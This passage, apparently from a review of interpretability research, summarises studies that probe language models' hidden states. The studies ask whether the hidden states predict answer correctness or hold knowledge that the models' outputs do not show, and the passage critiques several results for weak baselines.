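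*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) separated difficulty from the visible text in a different way. Kirin used Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin sampled several solutions to logic puzzles and trained a probe to predict which would end with the right answer.

An earlier version of the test used all the text before the line that announced the final answer. An audit found that 56% of the answers in one set had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe may only have been checking an answer already in the text. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded solutions that had already stated an answer by then.

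On these short openings, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own words. But on 1,164 further questions, that confidence combined with simple facts about the puzzle predicted success about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC by about 0.05, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

In 73 pairs of attempts at the same puzzle, where one attempt went on to succeed and the other to fail, the probe gave the successful one a higher score 74% of the time. With so few pairs, the true share could plausibly be from about 64% to 84%, but it is very likely above half. General difficulty can't explain this difference, because both attempts were at the same puzzle. The text of the attempts might explain it, because a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens predicted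 success about as well. Both predictions may rely on signs that a solution has started badly.

The signal had some practical value for finished answers. Using a probe to decide when to abstain raised the accuracy of accepted answers by 4.2 points at 70% coverage. But once the model had finished several attempts at a question, the agreement among them was such a good guide that the early probe added nothing measurable. The comparison within questions was inconclusive on grade-school math and on a second version of the model.

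### Answers that models hold but do not give

Some experiments find that models contain knowledge their answers don't show. If the right answer can be read from a model's hidden state when it gives a wrong one, the usual measure of capability is too low, and the remedy may be to find a better way to extract the answer instead of having the model abstain.

Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even on logical structures absent from its training, and it reached 0.90 on invalid conclusions made from the same words as the valid ones. A general text encoder reached only 0.64, so wording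 does not explain the result.

Most of this hidden information about validity was also in the model's output probabilities. The model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" every time, but the difference was larger for valid conclusions, and ranking the conclusions by that difference gave an AUROC of 0.89. Requiring a larger difference before accepting a "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In Qwen3 8B, the probe added almost nothing to the output probabilities, reaching 0.99 compared with their 0.98.

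The probe had detected whether a conclusion was valid, which is knowledge of logic rather than of the model's limits. A probe on Phi-3.5, a model from another family, did even better on the same conclusions. The method can also find little sign of a hidden answer. When the model had to track an ant along a long path through a grid, the output's AUROC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58.

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained probes to pick the right option and compared the probes' choices with those of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the probes were about 20 points more accurate than the models. On science and medical questions the difference was close to zero, and on reasoning tasks it was between 2.5 and 5.5 points.

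One of their results concerns abstention on BBQ, a test of social bias in which "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions. Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38% to 51% and were 11 to 29 points more accurate. Park and colleagues suspect that models tend to give a definite answer even when their hidden states contain the better one. But some of the gain may come from the probes having learned from labeled examples how often "undetermined" was right, information the model was not given.

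Whether a model's hidden states appear to hold more knowledge than its answers show can depend on how those answers are measured. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues' *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) concluded that they do hold more, but the current version of the paper answers "Mostly Not". The earlier version took the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers in 50 labeled examples and used it to score the options in new questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this method picked the right option 66.5% of the time with Gemma 2 2B, compared with 44.4% for choosing the option whose words had the highest probability under the model.

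The current version covers 12 models, and the hidden-state method does worse than the models' own output in all 36 comparisons, with TruthfulQA as the exception. A weak baseline probably explains much of the original result, because the probability of an option's exact words depends on its phrasing as well as its truth. Park and colleagues let their models choose an option directly and found almost no gap on ARC-Challenge. Both teams found a large gap on TruthfulQA. The models may know the correct answers there but give popular misconceptions instead, though a probe trained on the test's own answers may also learn how its correct options tend to be written.

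In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied questions without answer options and added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin the right answer. In one example, "Saint", "St" and "C" could all begin the name of Saint Basil's Cathedral, and together they had about half the probability. But "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow", was more likely than any one of them, so the model gave the wrong answer.

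Post-trained Qwen and Llama models assigned at least a 20% probability to the beginning of the right answer in 16% to 47% of their wrong answers. This share rose with model size in both families. In about 80% of these cases, the model started with a token that fitted the right answer and then went wrong. Answering "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith", for example, is weak evidence that the model had the right answer available. The cases where the first token was already wrong are clearer evidence, but they made up only 3% to 10% of all errors.

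These clearer cases also became harder to detect from the outside. The average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 in the smallest post-trained Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, while in base models it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Yeom and colleagues conclude that post-training makes large models put more probability on a single answer, whether it is right or wrong. Their measure can't be used to decide when to abstain, because it requires knowing the right answer.

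In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public, so they could check whether it contained a given fact. They report that rare facts were 84% separable in the models' hidden states, while the models answered only 54% of the questions about them correctly. Separability and accuracy are different quantities, so the 30-point gap is not the share of facts that the models held but could not give.

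The team also asked the models to judge their own answers. They report reliable judgements on material from the training text, at about 83%, and chance-level ones on later events. On questions about academic texts it had been trained on, the model with 32 billion parameters judged 83.8% of its answers correctly, but approving every answer would have scored 83.0%, because that is the share it got right. On news after its training, it judged 54.8% of its answers correctly, while rejecting every answer would have scored 56.4%. The version with 7 billion parameters seems to have rejected nearly all of its answers to the academic questions, since it got 75.5% of them right but judged only 28.0% of its answers correctly.

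A similar calculation weakens a result from *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026). Probes judged the validity of candidate answers correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model was wrong, which the paper calls a failure to externalize. If the probe's verdicts were independent of the model's, we would expect 33% (0.66 × 0.50). The probes did detect validity more accurately than the models reported it, but the 32% figure adds no evidence beyond the two accuracy rates.

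Numerical estimates give some further support for hidden knowledge. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states with a few dozen labeled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text output, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model. Labeled examples can correct a consistent error in a language model's estimates, but the linear model could also be more accurate than the text output on a statistic for which it had no labels, after training on other statistics.

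For obscure facts, however, little knowledge seems recoverable. In the Arabic data, 91% to 98% of the facts labeled unknown got no right answer in eight attempts, and at most 0.21% of the unknown facts got a hedged answer that contained the right one. Aijaz and colleagues therefore attribute most of the unknown facts to missing knowledge, although they acknowledge that their experiments can't fully distinguish absent facts from those that can't be retrieved.

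A signal that an answer is going wrong also may not help a model correct it. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, had models stop while solving math problems and ask a question, which a second copy of the same model usually answered. A probe on the hidden states before and after the question predicted whether the solution would succeed. When the researchers used the probe to decide where to intervene, the interventions were as likely to spoil a correct solution as to rescue a wrong one. The same signal could still be useful to a system that only has to abstain, provided it is accurate enough. The average squared error of the probe's forecasts was between 0.12 and 0.16. On problems a model solves 90% of the time, always forecasting a 90% chance of success would give an error of only 0.09, so these scores alone do not show that the probe could pick out the failures.
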